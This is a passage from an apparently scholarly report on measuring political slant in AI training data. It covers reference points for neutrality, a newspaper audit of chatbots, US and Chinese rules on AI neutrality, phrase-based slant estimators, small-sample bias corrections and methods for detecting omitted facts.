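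They had some basis for this, since more than 700 scientists had reviewed the IPCC's first report at a conference in 1990 and then urged countries to act immediately. But a preference for mandatory measures depends on how people weigh costs now against harms later and how far they think governments should direct the economy, and climate scientists have no special authority on either question. *boykoff revisited*, a 2008 post on the blog Inkstain, made this criticism while accepting that coverage of the causes had been falsely balanced. It also pointed out that Max Boykoff had since changed what he counted as settled. In a 2008 article, he treated the human contribution as settled science but called the seriousness of the threat "a judgment call, worth legitimate debate and discussion".

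An auditor can partly avoid both errors by splitting an issue into factual and value questions and using a different reference for each. People sometimes dispute the split too, but it would have been easy enough to make in the climate study.

### Public opinion, other sources and mirrored questions

Public opinion is a natural reference for value questions. If 60% of voters want lower taxes, the auditor might expect about 60% of the arguments about taxes in a dataset to favor lowering them. The justification is democratic, so it doesn't apply to questions of fact, where a majority can be wrong. Opinion also changes over time and differs between countries, so the same dataset could be neutral in one year or country and slanted in another.

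Another option is the average across many sources. An auditor could score many newspapers by how closely their wording matches that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did, and then treat the average score as neutral. This assumes that the sources' leanings cancel out, which they don't if the sources share a habit. Boykoff and Boykoff found that, on average, four American newspapers gave false balance in about half their stories on the causes of warming between 1990 and 2002. Measured against that average, a newspaper that did the same would have looked close to neutral. Copying also skews the average. The Chinese web text that Waight and colleagues searched contains many copies of state media articles, so averaging over it would build some of the government's line into the reference.

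The auditor could also use one other dataset built for the same purpose, such as a competitor's set of tax questions or the developer's own previous version. This assumes only that the two should cover the same material. But both may be slanted, and the comparison can't reveal a slant they share.

Symmetric treatment needs no outside data. The auditor pairs each question with its mirror image, such as the risks of cutting taxes and the risks of raising them, and checks whether the answers are equally long, warm and full of caveats. This fits Phan and colleagues' view of bias as inconsistency. The check is unreliable when accurate answers should differ in these ways. For example, an accurate account of the benefits of measles vaccination should be longer and more confident than an account of the benefits of refusing it. The check can also miss slant in which findings were selected. The tax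 dataset could pass by describing all 200 of its findings in the same even tone, even if 150 of them favored one side.

### The Washington Post's audit of chatbots

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published an audit in which the choice of reference determined much of the result. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen political questions from earlier research at Dartmouth and Stanford, and told them to answer in at most 30 words. A reporter sorted the answers by hand by whether they contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

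OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot, gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Schaul repeated each question five times to check the models' consistency and used another model to sort the repeats. That model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

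The reference here was a version of equal shares, in which a neutral answer includes both sides. At one point Schaul also compared answers with public opinion, noting that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek argued against the death penalty although most Americans have supported it for decades. A model that gave only arguments for the death penalty would match majority opinion but would still be one-sided under equal shares.

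The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a news report on the audit, objected that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Demanding a conservative answer on those topics would treat facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. The objection is strongest on the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and the audit counted its answer as balanced. Most conservatives would presumably reject conquest too, so a model's opposition to it is weak evidence of political slant.

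But the objection doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.5 also endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Evidence bears on all three without settling any of them. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the earlier study, told Schaul that on most political questions people have to take the facts and then "add your values on top of them". The evidence on such a question doesn't justify giving only one side's arguments. Hall's study also surveyed 10,000 Americans about models' answers and found that they preferred neutral ones, even to answers that matched their own party. That is a good reason for a company to want neutral answers, but it doesn't show that they are the most accurate.

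The 30-word limit is a separate problem because it forces a model to leave something out, and the share of one-sided answers falls when testers lift it. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI could not replicate the findings. The 80% figure is best read as describing very short answers.

The audit also covered outputs, not datasets. Schaul notes that a chatbot can pick up a political lean from the web text it was trained on, the company's choice of data, the workers who rate its answers or the instructions the company gives it. Testing the finished chatbot can't show which of these caused the lean. An auditor who sorted training examples in the same way would avoid that problem, but would still have to decide whether an answer that makes no case for conquest is slanted.

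### How governments define neutrality

Official rules in the United States mostly leave the choice of reference open, even for those who have to comply with them. President Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy and scientific inquiry first and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

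The order gives no reference for either principle, and its examples imply different ones. It objects that an image model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which is a complaint about accuracy, and that another model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races, which is a complaint about asymmetric treatment. The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a dogma and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Many social scientists regard these concepts as research subjects with their own findings, while supporters of the order regard them as political assumptions. An auditor who followed the order would take a side in that disagreement before counting any examples.

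Truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict. If a model truthfully reports the scientific consensus on the causes of global warming, an auditor who defines neutrality as giving each side equal space will mark the answer as slanted.

The neutrality rule covers only intentional slant, so a developer who copied tax findings from the best-organised website, with no political aim, would not have broken it. Even a deliberate tilt might be allowed if the developer made it public, since the order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments by releasing documents such as the model's instructions or evaluations.

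That December, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeated both principles but left DEI out of the wording on neutrality. Agencies must obtain basic documents from every vendor and may ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. Vought set no pass mark and did not ask vendors to measure the political mix of their training data. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

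Agencies differ in how strictly they apply the principles. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has softened its terms. Its June draft listed training-data selection among the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause mostly drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

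The GSA clause took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking will follow. The clause still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that an earlier draft, which used the same phrase, gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, such as a test for demographic bias.

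China's standards apply directly to training data and start from a list of forbidden content. The technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* defines a pass rate as the percentage of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed risks. The national standard that followed, from the Standardization Administration of China (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, it requires a manual check of 4,000 training items. It is formally a recommendation but becomes binding in practice when regulators cite it.

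A companion standard covers pretraining and finetuning data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. According to CSET's summary, the draft's idea of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. The final version, which also took effect in November 2025, may differ in wording.

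This kind of pass rate comes from judging one item at a time, as the fact-checker did with the tax dataset. Here, the check can create a slant. If reviewers remove accurate criticism of the government and keep accurate praise, every remaining item passes. The selection score, measured against the full pool of accurate reports, moves towards 1 as the pass rate approaches 100%.

### Findings that need no agreed reference

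Some comparisons hold whatever the reference is. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of findings for lower taxes in two datasets, and let *r* be the share that an unslanted dataset would have. The difference between their slants is

(a − r) − (b − r) = a − b

and *r* drops out. If the tax dataset has 75% and a competitor's has 55%, the first leans 20 percentage points further towards lower taxes, and people who disagree about *r* can all accept that. They do have to agree on which findings favour which side, and that the same reference should apply to both datasets. The result doesn't show which dataset is closer to neutral. If *r* is 50% it is the competitor's, and if *r* is 75% it is the tax dataset. The same subtraction works for two versions of one dataset, so an auditor can report that an update moved it to the left or right without ever defining the centre.

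An auditor with only one dataset can report the reference against which it would show no slant, which is 75% for the tax dataset. Anyone who thinks that fewer than three quarters of the relevant findings favour lower taxes should conclude that the dataset tilts towards lower taxes. If equal shares, a count of the evidence and a poll all give references between 40% and 65%, the dataset clearly tilts that way, by 10 to 35 points depending on the reference. Sometimes the developer has already chosen the reference. A company that advertises even coverage of both sides can't object when an auditor measures its data against an even split.

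None of these findings shows that the slant is wrong. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses an older distinction between bias as a neutral statistical term and "bias of moral import", meaning unfair discrimination. Stinson argues that the same rule can be harmless in one use and unfair in another. Alphabetical order is a fair way to arrange queues at a conference desk. But when school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers, those whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Likewise, few people would object if a campaign for lower taxes trained its own clearly labelled chatbot on the 150 and 50, but many would if a school used the same data for a civics tutor.

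## Estimating slant from word choice

A slant estimator places text on an ideological scale. To build one, researchers usually compare the vocabularies of people on each side whose politics are public, such as members of the US Congress. They then score a new text by which side's vocabulary it resembles. An auditor can score millions of words of training data this way quickly and without a pool of verified facts. The score mostly reflects framing and the choice of subjects, so it could miss the slant of the tax dataset, which comes from selection alone.

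Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, built an early estimator from citations of think tanks. They began with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates members of Congress by their votes. They then counted how often each member cited various think tanks in speeches, and how often each news outlet cited the same ones. In their simplified example, the *New York Times* cites one of two think tanks twice as often as the other. The newspaper then gets the typical score of members of Congress who cite the two in the same ratio. The method placed 18 of 20 national outlets left of centre.

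An article on the economics site VoxEU describes two problems with this result. Brendan Nyhan pointed out that journalists and politicians often cite think tanks for different reasons, so the same citation may mean different things. John Gasper found that dropping one group, the National Taxpayers Union, from the count essentially eliminates the liberal bias. Estimators that use phrases instead of think tanks also have both problems.

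### Gentzkow and Shapiro's index

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily newspapers using automatically selected phrases instead of the list of think tanks. They counted how often each speaker used every two- and three-word phrase in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress. A script first removed very common words and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase. They then dropped phrases that would not help score a newspaper, such as "yield the remainder of my time", which members of Congress often say but newspapers almost never print, and "third quarter", which newspapers print constantly but which has no political content.

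To find the partisan phrases among the rest, they used Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far two groups' counts depart from what equal habits would produce. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Then

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

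(The textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but that total is the same for every phrase of a given length, so the ranking doesn't change.)

The textbook χ² is less easily inflated by chance than the simpler ratio of one party's count to the other's. When the parties speak about equally often and the phrase is rare, χ² is roughly (R − D)²/(R + D), where R and D are the Republican and Democratic counts. If Republicans use a phrase three times and Democrats never do, the ratio is infinite but χ² is only about 3. For "death tax", which Republicans used 365 times and Democrats 35 times, χ² is about 272.

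Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. The parties had chosen many of these phrases deliberately. In a 2005 memo on President Bush's plan for Social Security, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". "Personal accounts" was among the most Republican phrases in Congress, and "private accounts" was among the most Democratic.

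The next step is to build the scale. For each member of Congress c, Gentzkow and Shapiro took y_c, the share of the two-party vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state in 2004, as a measure of ideology. They also calculated f_pc, the share that phrase p made up of all the member's uses of the 1,000 phrases. Then they fitted a straight line for each phrase:

f_pc = a_p + b_p·y_c + error

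The slope b_p is positive if members from more Republican areas use the phrase more, and negative if they use it less. A newspaper n has phrase shares f_pn but no known ideology, so they ran the calculation in the other direction and looked for the value of y that best fits all 1,000 phrases at once:

ŷ_n = Σ b_p(f_pn − a_p) / Σ b_p²

Phrases with a slope near zero barely affect the estimate. The estimate is Bush's expected vote share in the district of a member of Congress who uses the phrases at the same rates as the newspaper.

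The index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, the estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual scores, so ideology explains 37% of the variation in the index (0.61 squared). If the index is no noisier for newspapers, the other 63% of the differences between them is noise. The index's estimates for newspapers had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings on the website Mondo Times. Those ratings are rough, because most papers had only a few raters, who were judging the opinion pages as well as the news.

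The newspapers also supplied a lot of text. The average one used the 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005, and even papers in the bottom quarter by circulation used them more than 4,000 times on average. A finetuning set of 200 answers of 150 words each has 30,000 words, so it would need a partisan phrase every seven or eight words to match those smaller papers.

### A worked example with two phrases

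The formula is easier to follow with a vocabulary of only two phrases. In 2005 Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, so they chose "death tax" in 365 of 411 mentions, or 88.8%. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times, which is 15.2%. Now suppose an auditor finds 50 mentions of the tax in a training set, 20 of which say "death tax". That is 40%. If Democrats are at 0 on the scale and Republicans at 1, the dataset's position is

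(0.400 − 0.152) / (0.888 − 0.152) = 0.34

or about a third of the way from the Democratic rate to the Republican one. Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula gives the same answer here, with a = 0.152 and b = 0.736 for "death tax".

They also report that the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax" that year, while the more conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often, so both newspapers can be placed on the same scale.

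| Source | Share of mentions that say "death tax" | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 6.8% | −0.11 |
| Democrats in Congress | 15.2% | 0 |
| Example dataset | 40.0% | 0.34 |
| *Washington Times* | 43.5% | 0.38 |
| Republicans in Congress | 88.8% | 1 |

The dataset is closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in Congress, but it is almost as far right as the conservative newspaper. The midpoint of the scale is therefore not neutral. "Estate tax" is the ordinary legal name, so a writer with no political aim would probably use it most of the time and score well below 0.5. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with an unbiased benchmark. An auditor also needs a reference for comparison, preferably ordinary text of the same kind as the dataset.

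Fifty mentions is also a small sample. Even if each mention were an independent choice, the 95% interval for the dataset's position would run from 0.15 to 0.52.

### Why small samples exaggerate differences

An auditor may want to measure how much two sets of text differ, as well as where one of them falls on a scale. The obvious way to calculate this difference is very inaccurate when there are many possible phrases and little text. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) shows how large the error can be and how to correct it.

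They define partisanship as the probability that a neutral observer, who starts at even odds and knows how each party talks, can expect to assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase. Let q_j^R and q_j^D be the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j. An observer who hears phrase j should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρ_j = q_j^R / (q_j^R + q_j^D)

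Partisanship averages this belief over both parties and all phrases:

π = ½ Σ q_j^R·ρ_j + ½ Σ q_j^D·(1 − ρ_j)

π ranges from 0.5, when the parties talk identically, to 1, when they have no phrases in common. For the two names of the tax, π is 0.77. π is also the chance that an observer who guesses "Republican" with probability ρ_j guesses the speaker's party correctly.

The naive way to estimate π is to put the observed frequencies into the formula. Suppose two groups of writers have the same habits, and each writes 100 phrases drawn from 10,000 equally likely ones. On average, only one phrase will appear in both groups. The other 99 in each group look like perfect markers of that group, so the naive estimate is about 0.995 when the true value is 0.5. This finite-sample bias arises because the formula uses the same text to measure both how often a group uses a phrase and how strongly the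 phrase indicates that group, so a chance excess of a phrase raises both numbers.

More text reduces the bias, but even the congressional record is too small to eliminate it. Gentzkow and colleagues had 287 million phrases spoken in Congress from 1873 to 2016, with a vocabulary of 508,352 distinct phrases. The naive estimate still made the language of earlier decades look much more partisan than it was. Dropping 99% of the vocabulary did not fully remove the bias.

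Their simplest correction is the leave-out estimator. It takes one speaker at a time and judges that speaker's phrases using only what everybody else said:

π̂ = ½ · (1/N_R) Σ_{i in R} q̂_i·ρ̂_{−i} + ½ · (1/N_D) Σ_{i in D} q̂_i·(1 − ρ̂_{−i})

Here N_R and N_D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic speakers, q̂_i is the list of speaker i's phrase frequencies, and ρ̂_{−i} is the list of beliefs calculated without speaker i. The dot product multiplies the two lists phrase by phrase and adds the results. The estimator ignores phrases that only one speaker used. Because ρ̂_{−i} excludes speaker i, that speaker's chance word choices can no longer make the phrases they used seem more partisan than they are, which removes most of the bias.

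In a permutation test, the researchers randomly shuffled the party labels among the speakers and repeated the whole calculation. Random labels remove any real difference between the groups, so a sound estimator should return about 0.5. The leave-out estimator did, but the naive one stayed far from 0.5 and rose and fell over the years much as it had with the real labels. Most of the history of partisanship it appeared to show was therefore an artefact.

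For their main results, Gentzkow and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator that shrinks each phrase's party effect towards zero and adjusts for things like the speaker's region. They reported the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 phrases after cleaning. That chance was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, but it reached 73% by 2007–09.

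A 150-word answer in a finetuning set is about as long as a one-minute speech. If an observer can be only 73% sure of a professional politician's party after a minute of speech, an auditor should expect to learn very little from a single answer written to sound neutral. Word choice is better suited to judging the dataset as a whole.

### Congressional phrases in AI-generated text

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, used congressional phrases to estimate the slant of text written by language models. Rozado applied the same chi-squared statistic to the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022 to find 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, and used *New York Times* articles to filter out phrases that people rarely use outside Congress. The Democratic phrases included "gun violence" and "minimum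 wage", and the Republican ones included "southern border" and "government spending".

Each model wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, which comes to about 5,000 short texts. Rozado compared how often the models and each party used the 2,000 phrases. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of frequencies differ and is zero when they are identical. The score was the divergence from Democrats minus the divergence from Republicans, so a negative score means a model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

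All 20 conversational models had negative scores. Six base models, which had been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants, leaned the same way but much less. Rozado also tested two models finetuned on politically skewed data. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

That last result makes the zero point doubtful. RightwingGPT may be less extreme than its counterpart. But Rozado suggests, while calling it speculative, that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", in which case a model that wrote ordinary English would score as a Democrat. The prompts may also have affected the scores. "Voting rights" was both a topic Rozado asked about and a Democratic phrase, so a model could have repeated it from the question. The scores are safer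 evidence of how the models differ than of whether any one of them is left of centre.

To check the method, Rozado scored a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with bias ratings from the company AllSides. The correlation was 0.80, twice what Gentzkow and Shapiro had found with reader ratings. Each of Rozado's scores drew on a full year of an outlet's articles in the sample.

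### Choosing texts to anchor the scale

The method does much worse on short texts from a different medium. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a phrase model on speeches in Congress from 2015 and 2016. Its predictions for members of Congress left out of the training data correlated at 0.85 with their voting-based ideology scores. For 250 segments of television news, each about 800 words long, its predictions correlated at only 0.225 with liberal-to-conservative ratings by three trained assistants.

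They also adapted the word-choice model of Gentzkow and colleagues, this time comparing segments from the cable channels Fox News, MSNBC and CNN with news from the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.82 on 224 cable segments, while an LLM annotator reached 0.92 on all 250 segments. The two phrase methods differ in their statistics as well as their comparison texts, so the choice of texts may not explain the whole gap between them. The gap is still a good reason to anchor the scale on text of the same kind as the dataset.

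Yan, Das and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, using three pairs of sources. They trained classifiers to separate Republicans from Democrats in Congress, the conservative news site Townhall from the liberal Salon, and the conservative encyclopedia Conservapedia from its liberal rival RationalWiki. Each classifier did very well on text from its own source and mostly poorly on the others. Classifiers trained on Congress had some success with the two news sites, especially on taxes, health policy and climate change, but failed on abortion. Classifiers trained on the news sites did not work on Congress.

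Yan and colleagues found that a classifier is likely to transfer on the topics where it does best on its own source, so an auditor can identify those topics in advance. They also found that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to how extreme a text is. Among members of the same party, confidence had almost no relation to how liberal or conservative their voting was, so a dataset that scores twice as far to the right as another is not necessarily twice as slanted.

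For a set of policy questions and answers, explainers from campaign groups or think tanks on both sides would be closer anchors than speeches. An auditor could also have a language model answer the dataset's own questions once from the left and once from the right, as Graham and colleagues did to make their economics data. This keeps the subject and format the same, but the scale would measure how closely the text resembles one model's portrayal of the left and the right, which may be a caricature.

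### Question-answer pairs and topics

In a question-answer dataset, the questions and answers need separate scores. A question's wording can be slanted, and the answer often repeats it. If a question asks about the "death tax", an answer that uses the same term shows little about the answer's own slant. *C-QUERI* (2025), a study of congressional hearings, offers some evidence that questions can reveal more than answers. A language model finetuned to identify the questioner's party scored 59.0% with the questions and 54.7% with the witnesses' answers, against about 52% for a simple baseline. The gap may not carry over to answers written by chatbots. But finetuning usually trains a model to produce only the answers, and an auditor who pooled questions and answers could blame the answers for slant that was in the questions.

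To apply the leave-out estimator to training sets, the auditor can compare the audited dataset with a reference dataset instead of comparing two parties. In place of each speaker, it is safer to leave out all the question-answer pairs that come from the same finding or source document than to leave out one pair at a time. A developer may have written three versions of one finding, and these will share unusual phrases. If the auditor leaves out only one version, the other two still make its phrases appear to distinguish the datasets. The permutation test should also shuffle whole groups. If both datasets answer the same questions, the auditor can instead swap the two answers to each question at random.

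An estimate well above 0.5 that passes this test shows that the two datasets are worded differently, but the difference may not be political. One dataset may be more formal, or its author may often use the word "moreover". To find out whether the difference is political, the auditor has to look at the phrases that contribute most to the estimate, or check whether an anchored scale also separates the datasets.

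Measures based on word choice can also mistake topic for slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's list for 2005, the most Republican two-word phrase was "stem cell", because Congress was debating research on embryos. The Republican list also included "cell lines" and "cord blood", while the Democratic list included "credit card". A measure based on these phrases would rate a biology textbook as right-leaning and a personal finance guide as left-leaning because of their subjects.

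The remedy is to compare language on the same topic. Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes and immigration. They calculated partisanship within each topic, then averaged the results, weighting each topic by how often it was discussed. They also calculated how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from the topic alone. Most of the rise in partisanship since the 1990s came from how the parties talked about a given topic rather than which topics they chose. An auditor of a dataset about taxes can likewise pick phrases only from speeches about taxes. For a broader dataset, the auditor should keep the measures of wording and topic choice separate, since a heavy concentration on one side's favourite subjects may itself be a slant.

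### Phrases that mislead

Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the *Chicago Defender*, which has served Black readers in Chicago since 1905, because its estimated slant was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its matches were for "African American", a phrase that strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress but that the newspaper mostly used to describe the people its stories were about.

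A single phrase can do this because each phrase contributes its slope multiplied by its share of all matches, so a phrase with a steep slope and a large share can outweigh the other 999. A training set on sickle-cell disease or the history of jazz could get an extreme score for the same reason. An auditor can catch this by recalculating the score, leaving out the most influential phrases one at a time, much as Gasper did with the National Taxpayers Union. If the estimated slant depends on one phrase, somebody should read the passages that contain it.

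The link between a phrase and a party can also go out of date. "Rosa Parks" was one of the most Democratic phrases of 2005, the year the civil rights activist died. Other phrases shift from one party to the other. Gentzkow and colleagues list "minimum wage" as a Republican phrase in 1987–88, but it was on the Democratic list by 2005. "American people" was Democratic in 2007–08, when Democrats used it 278 times in every 100,000 phrases and Republicans 230 times. By 2015–16 it was Republican, with Republicans using it 327 times and Democrats 205.

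Researchers have updated the list in two ways. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) repeated the procedure on the 2021 Congressional Record to score comments on Reddit. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a list of 47 left-leaning and 51 right-leaning terms under the name "Gentzkow-Shapiro Partisan Phrases", with entries such as "climate crisis", "defund" and "woke" that reflect much more recent arguments. It also counts "equity", "progressive" and "union" as left-leaning. In a finetuning set about taxes and business, "progressive" describes a tax whose rate rises with income, and "equity" often means shares in a company. An accurate answer with either slant could contain both words. Repeating the procedure on new speeches is more work than adding terms by hand, but it at least tests whether the two parties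 use each phrase differently.

None of these lists will work for a dataset about another country. Rozado warns that results from a mostly American standpoint may not apply elsewhere. An auditor could build a new list from another parliament's records, and Gentzkow and colleagues cite studies of how speech differs by party in the British House of Commons and the Irish Dáil. But a single left-right scale may be a poor summary of a country with more than two main parties. China's legislature has no opposition party, so its records can't anchor both ends of the scale.

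Phrase counts also don't capture how a phrase is used. An answer explaining that opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax" gets the same score as one that adopts the name. A developer who knows which phrases are counted can also defeat the test by replacing all of them.

### Academic prose

The finetuning sets that most need an audit may contain hardly any party phrases. For example, the academic answers of Graham and colleagues on the tax base center on "economic distortions" and "distributional objectives", neither of which is among the top 120 phrases that Gentzkow and Shapiro listed.

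Such prose may still contain a signal, but finding it requires a different reference point. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) looked for politics in 62,888 journal articles and 17,503 working papers by economists. They labelled some of these economists as left or right based on campaign donations and signed petitions, then ranked phrases by chi-squared. None of the usual party phrases were among the most partisan. The right-leaning phrases included "rent seeking" and "median voter", and the left-leaning ones included "food stamps" and "welfare reform".

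"Stock return" was also on the right-leaning list, which probably reflects the politics of people who study finance more than any opinion about stocks. Jelveh and colleagues therefore let a phrase lean left in one field of economics and right in another. With that adjustment, their model predicted the politics of new authors reasonably well from their articles alone. The predictions were also related to the economists' findings. Among estimates of how strongly top earners respond to taxes, moving from the one whose author was predicted to be most left-wing to the one whose author was predicted to be most right-wing lowers the implied optimal tax rate from 84% to 58%.

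A soberly worded text can still be slanted. But Jelveh and colleagues had tens of thousands of whole articles, while a finetuning set may have only 200 short answers, often all written by the same language model. That model's writing habits could hide the differences in word choice that revealed the human authors' slant.

Nobody appears to have tested a phrase-based estimator on a finetuning set that is accurate but slanted. The economics answers would be a good first test because they come in matched left- and right-leaning versions, which Graham and colleagues plan to release. The leave-out estimator would probably tell the two versions apart, because "distortions" and "distributional" are likely to recur throughout. An auditor with only one version and a list of phrases from Congress would have a much harder job, and that situation is closer to a real audit.

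## Detecting which facts were left out

Word choice reveals little about which findings were left out, because those findings are not in the dataset. An auditor who doesn't know they exist can't notice that they are missing.

Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, describe the same problem for newspaper readers. Someone who sees no news on a subject can't easily tell whether nothing important happened or the editors chose not to report it. They argue that leaving out a story may therefore matter more than reporting it in a hostile tone. An auditor is better placed than a reader because they can look for what is missing.

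### Why reading the text is not enough

Language models that read one text at a time are good at spotting loaded wording but poor at spotting omissions. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which three language-model agents examine a text for biased wording, weak evidence and framing, then debate the unclear cases. Without any training on the task, the detector scored 83.4% on 1,000 test sentences, almost as high as the best trained model (84.1%). These are F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and missed cases.

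Joshi and colleagues then sorted 100 of the biased texts that the detector had passed as neutral. They attributed 46% of these misses to omission, 32% to the choice of sources and 22% to subtle framing. These percentages don't show what share of all omissions the detector caught. Each text was a single sentence of about 31 words. A sentence that short leaves out almost everything, so deciding which omission made it biased takes a lot of judgement.

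The detector's rules may also make omissions harder to detect. An agent that calls a text biased must quote a phrase from it as evidence, or its vote is not counted. This stops a model from inventing bias, but when the bias lies in a missing fact, the agent may have no phrase to quote.

People struggle with omissions too. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for several kinds of bias, including context bias, which covered omitted facts, unequal treatment of sources and gratuitous emotional detail. Agreement between people who rated the same article under the same definition was only 0.18 for context bias, compared with 0.56 for political bias, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yi found a similar weakness in models that saw only a message and some context. The models could often work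 out how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled when that depended on an omission.

Text from outside the dataset helps a great deal in detecting omissions. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, trained a model to judge whether a statement was important to a news event. Its F1 score rose from 62% with the statement alone to 87% when it was also given 100 words from a Reuters report on the same event. Joshi and colleagues suggest that their detector should also retrieve outside documents, but they didn't test this. A search that uses the dataset's wording may mostly find sources with the same slant, so it is safer to collect the facts separately.

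### Building the fact pool

Researchers have tested several steps of a fact-pool comparison, mostly on news, but no one seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on a training set.

The auditor begins by writing down the issue, the two sides and any limits of place and date. The issue should be narrow enough for two people to agree on which facts belong in the pool, such as "Should the United States cut income tax?", with evidence published since 2000, rather than just "taxes".

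Next the auditor collects facts from sources on several sides, without looking at the dataset. Jaradat and colleagues automated this for news. They gathered articles from 41 outlets with different politics, grouped them by event, and pooled all the sentences from the articles on each event. An article's omissions were the important statements in the pool that it didn't include. For tax policy, an auditor could ask think tanks and campaign groups on both sides for their strongest evidence, since each side has good reason to know the findings its opponents prefer not to mention. The auditor should also merge different reports of the same finding so that it counts once.

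How often a fact appears is a poor guide to whether it belongs. Jaradat and colleagues tried an older summarising program that rates a sentence as important if it resembles many others. It did worse than the other methods because crucial evidence may appear in very few articles.

The auditor then verifies each fact, because otherwise a careful developer would get a worse score for leaving out one side's false claims. Checkers who are stricter with one side can bias the pool of facts, so they should follow a written standard and keep a list of the claims they reject.

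Finally, people with different politics label which side each fact helps, without knowing whether it is in the dataset. This is difficult even for trained readers. In *All Things Considered*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two students mark which events in articles about a mass shooting and the end of the constitutional right to abortion favoured the outlet's own side. The students' agreement was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale like the one above. The best automatic method scored an F1 of 34% on the same task, against 29% for random guessing. In *Crossing the Aisle*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got 49% for events that favoured the outlet's side and 20% for events that went against it. Today's models are much stronger and may do better, but an auditor should check them against human labels before relying on them.

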